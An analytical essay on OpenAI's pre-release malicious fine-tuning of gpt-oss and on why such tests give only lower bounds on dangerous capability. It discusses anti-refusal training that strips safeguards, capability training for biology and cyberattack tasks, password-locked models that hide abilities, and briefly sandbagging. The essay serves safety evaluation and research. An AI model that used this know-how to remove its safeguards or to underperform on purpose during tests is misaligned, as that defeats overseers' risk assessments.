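# Limitations of worst-case fine-tuning evaluations for open-weight models: small training sets and simple scaffolding

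## What a worst-case fine-tuning evaluation measures

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own hardware and change it. A worst-case fine-tuning evaluation is a safety test for such models. Before release, the developer imitates an adversary by training the model further to make it as dangerous as possible in some domain, then measures how dangerous it has become. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and calls it malicious fine-tuning (MFT). When Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Open Technical Problems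 in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

### Why testing the released version is not enough

Users of a closed model send their requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor those requests, put filters around the model, ban accounts and withdraw the model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast that episode with gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. No one can recall those copies or monitor them centrally, and users can switch off any filters that come with them. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b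 & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it can neither add safeguards nor revoke access once the weights are out.

Developers of open-weight models have tended to report how often the released model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues regard this as a key flaw, since a determined attacker will use a modified version. Users can train refusals away, and a refusal rate may hide much of what the model can do. The released gpt-oss scored about zero on one set of biology questions because it declined to answer, so the score is not evidence of whether it could have answered correctly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company tests for severe risks, calls for evaluators to match their methods to the access an attacker will have, and gives fine-tuning as the example for models with published weights.

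### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and scaffolds

A developer builds a language model by pretraining it on an enormous corpus (trillions of text fragments for gpt-oss). The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct continuation more probable. Fine-tuning resumes this process with a much smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with an answer to imitate, and the algorithm raises the probability of that answer. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining because the starting parameters already encode language, facts and some reasoning. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of processor time to train gpt-oss-120b, and people who download the model don't have to repeat that training.

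Reinforcement learning (RL) can train a model without example answers. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. The evaluator therefore has to collect tasks that can be scored reliably. Capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), security exercises in which a player finds a string hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system, suit RL well because a program can check the answer. RL can strengthen approaches that nobody wrote down, but only if they appear in the model's attempts. If the grader only passes or fails each attempt and every attempt fails, the scores provide no information about how to change the parameters.

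A language model on its own only produces text. A scaffold is the software around it that supplies tools, memory, sub-agents and rules for choosing the next step. In a basic scaffold, the model writes a command, the software runs it in a terminal and adds the output to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of time. More elaborate scaffolds keep a record of progress and pass parts of the job to sub-agents. A scaffold changes what the model can do without changing its parameters, so someone can write a better one years after a release and apply it to the old weights. Evaluators use the word "elicitation" for everything they do to get a model's best performance, whether by training, prompting, tools or repeated attempts.

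### Two kinds of malicious fine-tuning

Wallace and colleagues distinguish two kinds of training an adversary might use. Anti-refusal training makes a model comply with requests its developer taught it to refuse. Capability training makes a model better at tasks in a dangerous domain, such as troubleshooting laboratory work or breaking into computer systems. They add that harmless training can also improve these capabilities, since general skill in science or security can be used for good or harm.

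*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for comparing safeguarded models with modified ones, estimates "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying a model's propensity to answer dangerous questions by its ability, which it approximates with harmless questions from neighbouring fields. A hypothetical model that answers 5% of dangerous requests and has an ability score of 0.60 has an effective capability of 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. If anti-refusal training makes the model answer every dangerous request, its effective capability rises to 0.60, even though it has learned nothing about the domain. Any further increase requires a higher ability score, which is the aim of capability training.

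*The Safety Gap Toolkit* covers two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both, the difference between the safeguarded and modified models was greater for larger models, as expected if refusals hide more ability in larger models. However, two families is a small sample, and both had fairly light safeguards. Using harmless questions may also overstate the danger if a model is worse at harmful ones.

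The two kinds of training probably need very different data. Refusal is a broad habit, so a model that learns to comply with a modest sample of requests will tend to comply with similar ones. Models already have the knowledge behind the answers, mostly from pretraining, and Casper and colleagues report that fairly short further training has repeatedly undone the safeguards in open-weight models. Capability training, by contrast, has to cover the skills themselves, and a model trained mainly on cryptography puzzles may get better at them without getting better at finding flaws in real software. Wallace and colleagues list the limited size and diversity of their training sets first among the reasons they might have fallen short of the model's maximum capability. An evaluator can therefore remove refusals completely and see scores jump, yet learn little about how capable the model could become.

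The distinction is less sharp in practice. Some capability training mostly strengthens abilities that the model already shows occasionally, and a small, well-chosen dataset can improve these substantially. Casper and colleagues cite work in which training on a few examples, combined with longer reasoning, raised models well above their advertised performance. At the other extreme, the model may lack the relevant facts. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that further pretraining on data that includes such material could yield gains that RL would not.

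### The lower bound and the elicitation gap

Suppose we fix a benchmark and an adversary with a given budget of money, computing power, skill and time. A strategy is a complete plan of attack on the benchmark: a dataset, a training method, a scaffold and a number of attempts. Let C* be the best score over every strategy within the adversary's budget, and let C be the best score over the strategies that the evaluator tested. If the tested strategies all lie within the budget, they form a subset of the adversary's options, and the maximum over a subset cannot exceed the maximum over the whole. Hence

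C ≤ C*

with equality only if the evaluator happened to try one of the best strategies. The difference, C* − C, is the elicitation gap. Nobody can read its size off the test results, because C* depends on strategies that nobody ran.

One high score on a worst-case fine-tuning evaluation shows that a model can reach a dangerous level of capability, but any number of low scores leaves open that another strategy would do better. The evaluation therefore gives a lower bound on the model's maximum capability, and "worst-case" describes what the evaluators are looking for. OpenAI's wording varies. In the model card, OpenAI writes of "maximum elicitation conditions" meant to test the model's upper-bound capabilities, while in the Preparedness Framework it treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. The second wording is accurate. *Restricting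 the Model, Missing the System* (2026) applies it to developers' capability evaluations in general, on the grounds that an outsider with a better scaffold, more computing power or different intuitions about the model can exceed the developer's figure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly concludes that current tests across the field cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

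To see how the gap can arise, suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and an adversary has only four strategies. The evaluator tries three of them.

| Strategy | Tested? | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-refusal training, basic scaffold | Yes | 31 |
| The same, plus capability training on a small dataset | Yes | 38 |
| The same again, with several attempts at each task | Yes | 41 |
| Capability training on a large, varied dataset, with a scaffold that uses sub-agents | No | 55 |

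Here C is 41, C* is 55 and the elicitation gap is 14 tasks. The evaluator sees only the first three rows, where the gains shrink from seven tasks to three, and might reasonably conclude that the model is close to its limit. Testing the larger dataset and the better scaffold separately might not have revealed the gap. A model may need the extra training before it can use sub-agents, in which case neither change would appear to help on its own.

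The inequality holds for true scores, but evaluators measure noisy ones, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. Wallace and colleagues report confidence intervals several percentage points wide on some of their tests, so a measured C could exceed the true C* by chance. Published weights also stay in circulation while scaffolds and training methods improve, so the C* that matters for a release includes strategies that nobody has invented yet.

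### When the gap changes a release decision

Whether an elicitation gap matters depends on the capability level that would stop a release, which for OpenAI is High. OpenAI defines High capabilities as those that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provide. In cybersecurity, it must remove existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. A higher level, Critical, covers qualitatively new threats.

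These definitions date from April 2025 and applied when OpenAI tested gpt-oss. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It still used the levels in September, when *Path to Astra* designated the company's first Critical model for cybersecurity.

The High level describes what a model lets people do, so no benchmark measures it directly. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores at which a model may have reached High. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence. If H is one of these threshold scores, a test misleads the decision-makers when C is below H but C* is not, which means the elicitation gap is at least H − C.

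In the example above, C was 41 and the gap was 14 tasks. If H is 45, the margin is four tasks, which is smaller than the gap, so the developer releases a model that an adversary can push past the threshold. If H is 80, the margin is 39 tasks, and the same gap doesn't affect the decision. If H is 35, the model has already crossed the threshold, and the developer doesn't need to know C*. A developer therefore needs good reason to think that the gap is smaller than the margin, but doesn't need a precise estimate of the ceiling. How hard this is to establish depends almost entirely on the size of the margin.

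A narrow margin provides little reassurance on tasks where a model works as an agent. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites findings by the evaluation organisation METR that changes in elicitation affected performance on some agentic tasks much more than changes of model version did. Even a wide margin is measured on a proxy, so if the benchmark tests the wrong skills, 39 unsolved tasks may correspond to very little real protection. The High level also concerns absolute risk, meaning how dangerous a model is in itself, and does not cover how much a release adds to what is already available.

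### What would make the estimate credible

No finite set of tests can prove that C equals C*, but gains that level off are one kind of evidence that a large gap is unlikely. If an evaluator doubles the training data twice and the score barely moves, more data of the same sort will probably not help an adversary much. This evidence applies only to the factor the evaluator varied. For example, evaluators cannot predict the effect of a new scaffold from a flat curve for repeated attempts. The curve may also be flat because the model is underperforming on purpose (sandbagging). OpenAI recommends that evaluators respond to sandbagging by changing their elicitation or falling back on a cautious upper estimate.

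Trying varied strategies helps with the first of these problems. Several quite different strategies that end near the same score are better evidence of a limit than ten versions of one strategy, provided they do not share a weakness such as the same narrow dataset. But Casper and colleagues point out that even ordinary fine-tuning varies in data, algorithm, length and settings, that exhaustive testing would cost too much, and that safeguards that withstand some attacks fail against others. No one yet knows which configurations are redundant. An evaluator who has tried several approaches has tested only a sample of the possible strategies, and that sample reflects the team's particular skills.

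An evaluation gives the strongest grounds for confidence when the evaluator is better equipped than the adversary. C ≤ C* rested on the assumption that the adversary could do everything the evaluator tried. If the evaluator uses methods beyond the adversary's means, C may exceed what that adversary could reach. Wallace and colleagues use this reasoning to help estimate an upper bound on the help a novice could get, noting that assembling some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have. They also used OpenAI's own RL methods and assumed an adversary with strong technical skills and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch.

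The argument works only if the evaluator is stronger than the adversary in the respects that matter. A leading AI company will train a model better than nearly everyone else, but a criminal group might know more about breaking into networks and write a better scaffold for it. A developer therefore has to say which adversary it has in mind and show that its own efforts match that adversary's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses this as a grading criterion and gave one company's framework half marks because it listed prompting, fine-tuning and tools as elicitation methods without linking them to what potential attackers could do. If the adversary is a well-funded state programme that can match the developer's training and add its own specialists, the evaluator has no advantage and C is again only a lower bound.

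## OpenAI's pre-release experiment on gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the gpt-oss model card and a paper in which Wallace and colleagues report their attempt to make the model dangerous. They wanted to know how gpt-oss compared with existing models in biology and cybersecurity, and how much more capable stronger elicitation could make it. They did not judge the model's overall risk in the paper. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group did that after reviewing the tests, and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High capability level in either domain.

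### The assumed adversary

Wallace and colleagues assume an adversary with technical skill, a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time, strong infrastructure for RL, and the ability to collect specialist data. They also assume the adversary cannot train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This excludes a few companies and governments, but they would have little use for OpenAI's weights because they could train a similar model themselves.

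To play this part, the researchers took a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b and continued its RL on the same system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They ran the model at its highest reasoning setting, where it reasons longest before answering. They expected gains in particular skills but no dramatic jump, because gpt-oss had already had extensive RL on a broad range of tasks. They tried supervised fine-tuning and alternative scaffolds only briefly, in cybersecurity. In terms of the inequality C ≤ C*, OpenAI concentrated on one family of strategies and sampled a few others.

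The researchers did not apply MFT to the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. They also left out AI self-improvement, the third category of risk that OpenAI tracks, because they judged that gpt-oss was far from High there and that a little extra training was unlikely to get it to that level. In the two remaining domains they used anti-refusal training, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering scores on general science questions.

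### Biology

OpenAI had the most reason to worry about biology. In July 2025 it had begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed model that carries out tasks on the web, as High capability in biology and chemistry.

The researchers trained the biology version of gpt-oss on public collections of biology and chemistry questions, datasets OpenAI had built internally, and artificial exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. They added the exercises because the model had lagged furthest behind specialists at troubleshooting in early experiments. They also trained it to browse the web, because browser access had raised earlier OpenAI models' scores on similar tests. The paper names the datasets but doesn't give their sizes, so outsiders can judge the variety of the biology data better than its quantity.

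OpenAI measured the result on four benchmarks of its own. The tacit-knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about know-how that specialists rarely write down. The long-form test asks about the stages of creating a biological threat, and an AI grader marks each answer against a detailed rubric. ProtocolQA has 108 short-answer questions about errors in published laboratory procedures. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built for this study, is based on 52 procedures that scientists transcribed from their own laboratory work and that do not appear online.

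The table gives the scores, in percent, that Wallace and colleagues report at each stage, and those of o3, a closed OpenAI model. The expert baselines were calculated in different ways. The 80% for tacit knowledge is the score of the experts' most common answers, while the 36.4% for TroubleshootingBench is the 80th percentile among 12 individual scientists.

| Version | Tacit knowledge | Long-form threat questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
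|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before MFT | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| With anti-refusal training | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Plus browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Plus biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3 with anti-refusal training and browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Expert baseline | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that most of the improvement came from anti-refusal training and browsing. Anti-refusal training accounts for 62.5 of the 71.5 points gained on the long-form questions, which the original model had refused to answer, and browsing added 8.4 points on tacit knowledge. The biology training added between 0.3 and 4.6 points, or about two on average. The confidence intervals are wide, so the smaller gains may be noise. The largest gain from it was on the long-form questions. Gryphon Scientific, a firm with expertise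 in dangerous biological agents, had helped OpenAI build that test and one of the training sets, so the model may partly have learned what sort of answer scores well on the rubric.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. The biology training made no visible difference on these tests, with three scores falling by between 0.6 and 1.8 points and the fourth rising by 0.3. On virology troubleshooting, gpt-oss did best with anti-refusal training and no browser, scoring 42.2%, while the fully trained version scored 36.4%. An adversary would use whichever version worked best, so the higher figure is the better lower bound on an adversary's performance on that test.

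OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and it used o3 as its main comparison. According to the paper's text, fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and trailed it on the other internal tests. In the paper's table, however, o3 is ahead on all four, and OpenAI's model card also ranks o3 first on tacit knowledge. The discrepancy matters little, because the two models differed by only about a point or less on tacit knowledge and the long-form questions. They also scored about the same on SecureBio's tests, averaging 50.1% and 50.4% on the three for which o3 has a score. The finding that gpt-oss remained below o3 therefore depends on troubleshooting, where o3 led by 11.0 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench.

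gpt-oss fell well short of the experts on troubleshooting. OpenAI uses the 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench as an indicative threshold, so H is 36.4. C is 25.7, which leaves a margin of 10.7 points, nearly ten times the 1.1 points that the biology training added. The ratio is almost the same on ProtocolQA, where the model was 25.8 points below the experts after a gain of 2.6. If extra data brings gains of roughly this size, an adversary would need a great deal of it to close these gaps. But OpenAI scored the models on one question for each of the 52 procedures in TroubleshootingBench, so the 10.7-point margin amounts to five or six questions.

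### Cybersecurity

OpenAI gathered CTFs from public competitions and sorted them by difficulty. The training set consisted of the 264 high-school, collegiate and uncategorised challenges, which covered cryptography, reverse engineering, web applications and several other fields. OpenAI kept the professional challenges for the final test and used Cybench, a separate public set of challenges, to decide when to stop training. The model worked in a terminal with common security tools installed and could browse the web, except for sites that published solutions.

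OpenAI also tested the model on five cyber ranges, which are emulated networks where an agent must chain many steps to reach a goal. It rated four ranges easy and one medium. OpenAI has no human scores for the ranges or the CTFs, but Wallace and colleagues expect that a security professional could solve all of the ranges and most of the CTFs.

Training barely changed the results. The score on professional challenges rose slightly but stayed within the confidence interval of the original model's score. Supervised fine-tuning and a scaffold that picked among several candidate actions each added at most four percentage points. In the model card, OpenAI reports that the trained model scored three percentage points below o3 on the professional set, counting a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. On the ranges, every model, including o3, scored 0% unaided.

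When every model scores zero on a test, the test cannot show whether training helped. A score of zero also does not mean that a model can never succeed. OpenAI reports 30 trials for each range evaluation, and a model with a 9.5% chance of success per attempt would fail all 30 about 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result on any single range therefore rules out a high success rate but not an occasional success, which might be enough for an adversary who can keep trying without being noticed.

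The two sources of improvement in biology, anti-refusal training and browsing, did not help in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals for the training to remove. The trained model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to weak general agentic capability, meaning the ability to carry out a long task with tools, more than to weak security skills. The model misjudged time limits, waited on slow commands, made errors in calling its tools, abandoned promising approaches and guessed when it should have kept working. Since gpt-oss had already had extensive training in agentic capability, they are not surprised that training on security challenges added so little.

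### Whether more data would have helped

This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, another few hundred cryptography puzzles would probably make little difference. Other data might still help, because a model can learn persistence and time management, and long tasks with many dependent steps seem the natural way to teach them. OpenAI trained the model only on CTFs and used its ranges only for testing, so the experiment did not test whether practice on longer operations would have fixed the failures that the researchers describe.

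The experiment also did not test how the number of training challenges affects performance. If the researchers had trained separate versions on 66, 132 and 264 challenges, similar scores would have been some evidence that adding more of the same kind would not help, but they report results for only one size. The gain they found was within the confidence interval, which is weaker evidence than a finding of no gain. A true improvement of a few points could easily go undetected in a test this noisy, and an improvement of that size from 264 challenges would be a reason to try several thousand.

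OpenAI could fairly reply that suitable data is hard to obtain, which raises an adversary's costs but doesn't show how capable the model would become if someone paid them. Since gpt-oss never completed a range unaided, RL on the ranges themselves might have had no successes to reinforce. Specialists would first have to build tasks of intermediate difficulty, which is slow and expensive.

Several of the failures, such as misread time limits and faulty tool calls, occur where the model interacts with the scaffold, the software around it. A better scaffold could catch some of them without any training. The researchers' own explanation therefore weakens the case for training on more puzzles and gives some support to the suspicion that a basic scaffold held the scores down.

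### Stated limitations and the use of the budget

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data was relatively small in scale and incomplete in its coverage of skills. In cybersecurity, it included plenty of cryptography challenges but no real-world zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. Finding a zero-day is considerably different from solving a CTF, which is designed to have a solution, because ordinary software may have no usable flaw.

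OpenAI's researchers used scaffolds that gave the model a browser or a terminal and little else. They cite earlier research in which more elaborate scaffolds improved agents' performance, and they suggest specialist security software and combinations of several models as other possible improvements. They also note that many harmful capabilities depend more on factual knowledge than on reasoning, which is why the filtered pretraining data concerned them. However, a comparison with another OpenAI model showed no sign that the reduced biology data had lowered gpt-oss's scores. Most of the biology tests use harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, so their scores are only indirect evidence of danger.

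Wallace and colleagues do not discuss how poorly the adversary's assumed budget fits the cybersecurity data. Even $1 million, the bottom of the seven-figure range, comes to almost $3,800 of computing time for each of the 264 challenges. (They give no figure for OpenAI's own spending.) A model that trains repeatedly on the same challenges eventually learns those challenges and stops improving on others, which is why the researchers used Cybench to choose a stopping point. Training can therefore end long before the money runs out, and the supply of tasks probably limited the result more than the budget did.

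An adversary with $1 million could spend part of it on computing and part on paying security specialists to write tasks. Wallace and colleagues explicitly assume that their adversary can collect data in the domain. OpenAI's cybersecurity test used a rich adversary's computing budget, but its challenges came largely from public competitions, and OpenAI did not try strategies that spend more of the budget on data. This criticism is weaker for biology, where OpenAI had expert-built material that an outsider would struggle to reproduce.

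### The wording of the paper and the model card

The model card's phrase "upper-bound capabilities" refers to the biology tests. A few pages later, OpenAI cautions that the cybersecurity (CTF) scores "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", because additional scaffolding or better elicitation could raise them substantially. The same caution applies to the biology scores, because OpenAI trained the biology version by the same method and the paper lists small training sets and simple tools as limitations of the whole study. Readers who take "upper-bound capabilities" as a description of the biology scores will therefore mistake lower bounds for upper bounds.

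The paper reports tests on a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card reports tests on the release version, so Wallace and colleagues warn that the numbers are not exactly comparable. The two documents also disagree about the cyber ranges. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% unless given hints, which implies that some succeeded with hints, but OpenAI states in the model card that no model solved any range, with or without hints. The difference in model version might account for this, but neither document explains it. Both report an unaided score of zero, so the discrepancy only affects how close to success the models appear to have been.

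There is a smaller inconsistency in the expert baseline for ProtocolQA. Wallace and colleagues call the 54% baseline an 80th-percentile score, while in the model card OpenAI calls it the experts' consensus and also gives a median of 42%. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 28.2%, well below both figures.

A version of the paper appeared in 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Its biology scores match those of August 2025, but the end of the abstract is different. In 2025 the authors wrote that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the conference version, Wallace and colleagues write that the results led them to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". This replaces a statement about the study's role in a decision with a claim about marginal risk, the danger that a release adds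 to what is already available. Such a claim is harder to establish with benchmarks, because they measure what a model can do and not what people will do with it. The abstract still describes the study as an attempt to "elicit maximum capabilities".

OpenAI later relied on these results when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content under a policy that the user supplies. Because their training included no additional biology or cybersecurity data, OpenAI concluded that the earlier worst-case estimates also applied to them. The inference is reasonable, but if the original tests underestimated what gpt-oss could be fine-tuned to do, the estimates are too low for the new models as well.

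### The case for OpenAI's estimate

The best argument in OpenAI's favour is that its researchers had training resources that few people who download gpt-oss can match. In the model card, the company stresses that they used a "field-leading training stack", the RL system behind its own reasoning models, which adds capabilities while preserving the way the model reasons. They could ask the colleagues who knew that system best about its settings. They also had the browsing data from Deep Research, OpenAI's web-research tool, and used o3 to help produce training exercises. Outside experts also examined the method, but METR (2025) reviewed only how OpenAI had tested the model, not whether it should release the weights.

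The argument is strongest in biology. OpenAI had an advantage in both training and data, yet the fine-tuned model was still far from expert performance on troubleshooting. gpt-oss also had an advantage in the comparison with o3, which had anti-refusal training and a browser but none of the extra biology training. Having several copies of the model vote on each answer did not raise the scores. A less skilled group would probably have done worse with the same material. To overturn the conclusion, an adversary would need a much better source of training data or a far better method than OpenAI's.

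In cybersecurity, OpenAI has little advantage beyond its training system, since anyone can collect challenges from public competitions. It therefore has to rely more on how far gpt-oss fell short of the High threshold. The definition of High refers to reasonably hardened targets, and gpt-oss could not complete even the easy ranges, which are simpler than a real company's network. Wallace and colleagues take such a poor result as a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need for autonomous attacks. That is fair for gpt-oss as they tested it, with a basic scaffold. But a score of zero does not show how close a model is to its first success, and better software or longer training tasks seem likely to reduce several of the failures they describe.

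## Experiments on the size and variety of training data

OpenAI's result from training gpt-oss on 264 security challenges doesn't show how the model would have done with several thousand. Other researchers have varied the amount of training, mostly on smaller models, with results ranging from models that reached nearly their full score after a handful of examples to models that were still improving when the data ran out. Much of the difference depends on whether the model already had the relevant ability.

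### Recovering a hidden ability

The clearest evidence that a small training set can be enough comes from models with deliberately hidden abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to do well only when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned these locked models without using the password. Each model's score with the password gave them a known target, so they could measure an elicitation gap directly.

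The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions. When answers were long, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. The variety of the training data mattered surprisingly little. Training on one branch of mathematics restored performance on the others, and training on one subject could unlock subjects that the researchers had locked with a different password.

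The quality of the examples mattered more. When the examples came from a weaker model and were often wrong, scores usually stayed well below the target, no matter how many the researchers used. RL could recover most of the hidden ability without any examples to imitate if the locked model's first attempts were good enough. RL did worse in mathematics because the locked model was imitating a model that hardly ever found a correct solution, which left few correct attempts to reinforce.

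An artificial lock may be easier to undo than a natural one. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch with the lock in place, instead of adding it afterwards, unlocking them took two to four times as much data, though the total was still small.

### Teaching a new ability

The password experiments leave open how much a large fine-tuning run can add to a model's abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues define a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt elicits it, and a prompt that supplies the ability itself doesn't count as reasonable. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask a model to translate like a professional but can't include a French–English dictionary.

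A locked model's parameters already encode the solutions, so training only has to change when the model uses them. One example of a proper answer can do that for thousands of problems at once. A model that lacks a skill has to learn it piece by piece.

The small gain from training on 264 challenges is decent evidence that gpt-oss had no large amount of hidden security skill that a little training would bring out. But it is weak evidence about what the model could learn from a larger set, because 264 challenges cannot cover most of what a security professional knows.

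### Security agents trained on more data

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a training set with almost the same number of challenges as OpenAI's. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, on 486 records of successful solutions to 274 CTFs, then tested them on 323 others. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, went from solving 22.0% of the test challenges to 31.9%. Its score rose almost linearly as the researchers added records, and it had not leveled off when they had used all their data.

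The gain amounts to about 32 more challenges solved, roughly 16 at high-school level, 11 at university level and five at professional level. The professional-level set had only 40 challenges, so the evidence is weakest for the kind of challenge that OpenAI used in its final test.

In *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the same team had also trained the same models on a much larger set. The table shows the percentage of test challenges each model solved.

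| Model size | No security training | 486 records (CTF-Dojo) | 9,464 records (Cyber-Zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 13.3 | 18.9 | 23.2 |
| 14 billion parameters | 20.1 | 25.7 | 29.1 |
| 32 billion parameters | 22.0 | 31.9 | 33.4 |

The largest model gained 9.9 points from 486 records and only 1.5 points more from a set 19 times as large. The small extra gain could reflect diminishing returns from size, but the two sets also differ in how they were made. The smaller one came from attempts on working challenges, where software could confirm that the solution was right, whereas the larger one came from simulated attempts. Confirmed records may be more useful for training than simulated ones, in which case a large set of confirmed records could do much better than either.

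*Cyber-Zero* also reports a cleaner comparison, which varied only the share of available challenges used for training (10%, 20%, 50% or 100%). Scores mostly rose with each increase. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 60.4% of the high-school challenges before training, 58.2% after training on a tenth of the data and 73.6% after training on all of it. The full set covered 4,610 distinct challenges, so a tenth covered at most about 460. An evaluator who stopped at a tenth would have concluded that training did not help this model on this test, and would have missed the 13-point gain from the full set.

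These results come from only one model on one set of challenges, and I would not expect the numbers to carry over to gpt-oss. They do show that a disappointing result from a few hundred challenges can precede a large improvement. The gains were smaller on professional challenges, possibly because simulated records are poor examples of the harder reasoning those challenges require.

Zhuo and colleagues also varied the number of records per challenge. On the university challenges, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 5.7% after training on one record per challenge and 9.9% after training on three. This partly supports OpenAI's approach, since RL draws many attempts from each challenge. OpenAI's 264 challenges therefore gave gpt-oss far more than 264 attempts to learn from, though the extra attempts did not add new kinds of problem.

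### Why demonstrations did not help gpt-oss

gpt-oss itself provides evidence against the idea that more examples are all it needed. Wallace and colleagues ran a precursor of o3 on the high-school and uncategorised challenges, kept its successful solutions and used them for supervised fine-tuning. gpt-oss did not improve. It did no better with a second version of the set, in which the solutions had been put into its own words to make them easier to imitate.

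Qwen3, by contrast, gained almost ten points from 486 records. The most likely reason is that Qwen3 still had much to learn about working in a terminal and persisting with a long task, which almost any successful record would demonstrate, whereas gpt-oss had already received extensive RL training in both.

The content of the demonstrations may also have limited gpt-oss's performance. OpenAI left the collegiate challenges out of this set and kept only successful solutions, which excluded any problem the precursor model could not solve. This left easier problems, while the final test consisted of professional ones. If gpt-oss could already do most of what the demonstrations showed, ten times as many would probably not have helped either. Demonstrations on harder problems might have helped, but the experiment did not include them.

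### Adding knowledge that pretraining left out

Experiments on filtered models come closer to testing whether fine-tuning can teach something new. Researchers remove a subject from the pretraining data, confirm that the model does badly on that subject, and then fine-tune it on the removed data.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models to learn patterns in protein sequences. They trained five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. The unfiltered models showed how well each filtered model would have done with the missing data, a comparison that OpenAI lacked. Filtering reduced performance more in the larger models, but a modest amount of further training on the withheld proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance.

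The amount of training needed to recover a capability depended on the size of the model and on the test. At 3 billion parameters, recovering the ability to predict missing parts of viral proteins took roughly two to five times as much computation as recovering the ability to predict the effects of mutations. An evaluator who stops training when one benchmark levels off may therefore stop too early for another. Maiwald and colleagues varied the length of training but did not compare datasets of different sizes. They also trained and tested the models on the same virus families, so the models never had to apply what they learned to an unfamiliar family.

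Fine-tuning has been less effective at restoring filtered knowledge in language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full dataset and some on versions without text about dual-use biology, which is useful for both research and weapons. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The researchers then trained the models on the kind of biology text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and some 300 million tokens (fragments of text). The filtered models substantially resisted relearning this material throughout, whereas safeguards added after pretraining had failed within a few hundred steps in earlier studies.

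Maiwald and colleagues describe this as evidence that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps, which would mean that 10,000 steps is enough to undo the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues instead claim that their models resisted training of up to that length. On that reading, undoing the filtering may take more than 10,000 steps, and nobody knows how many more.

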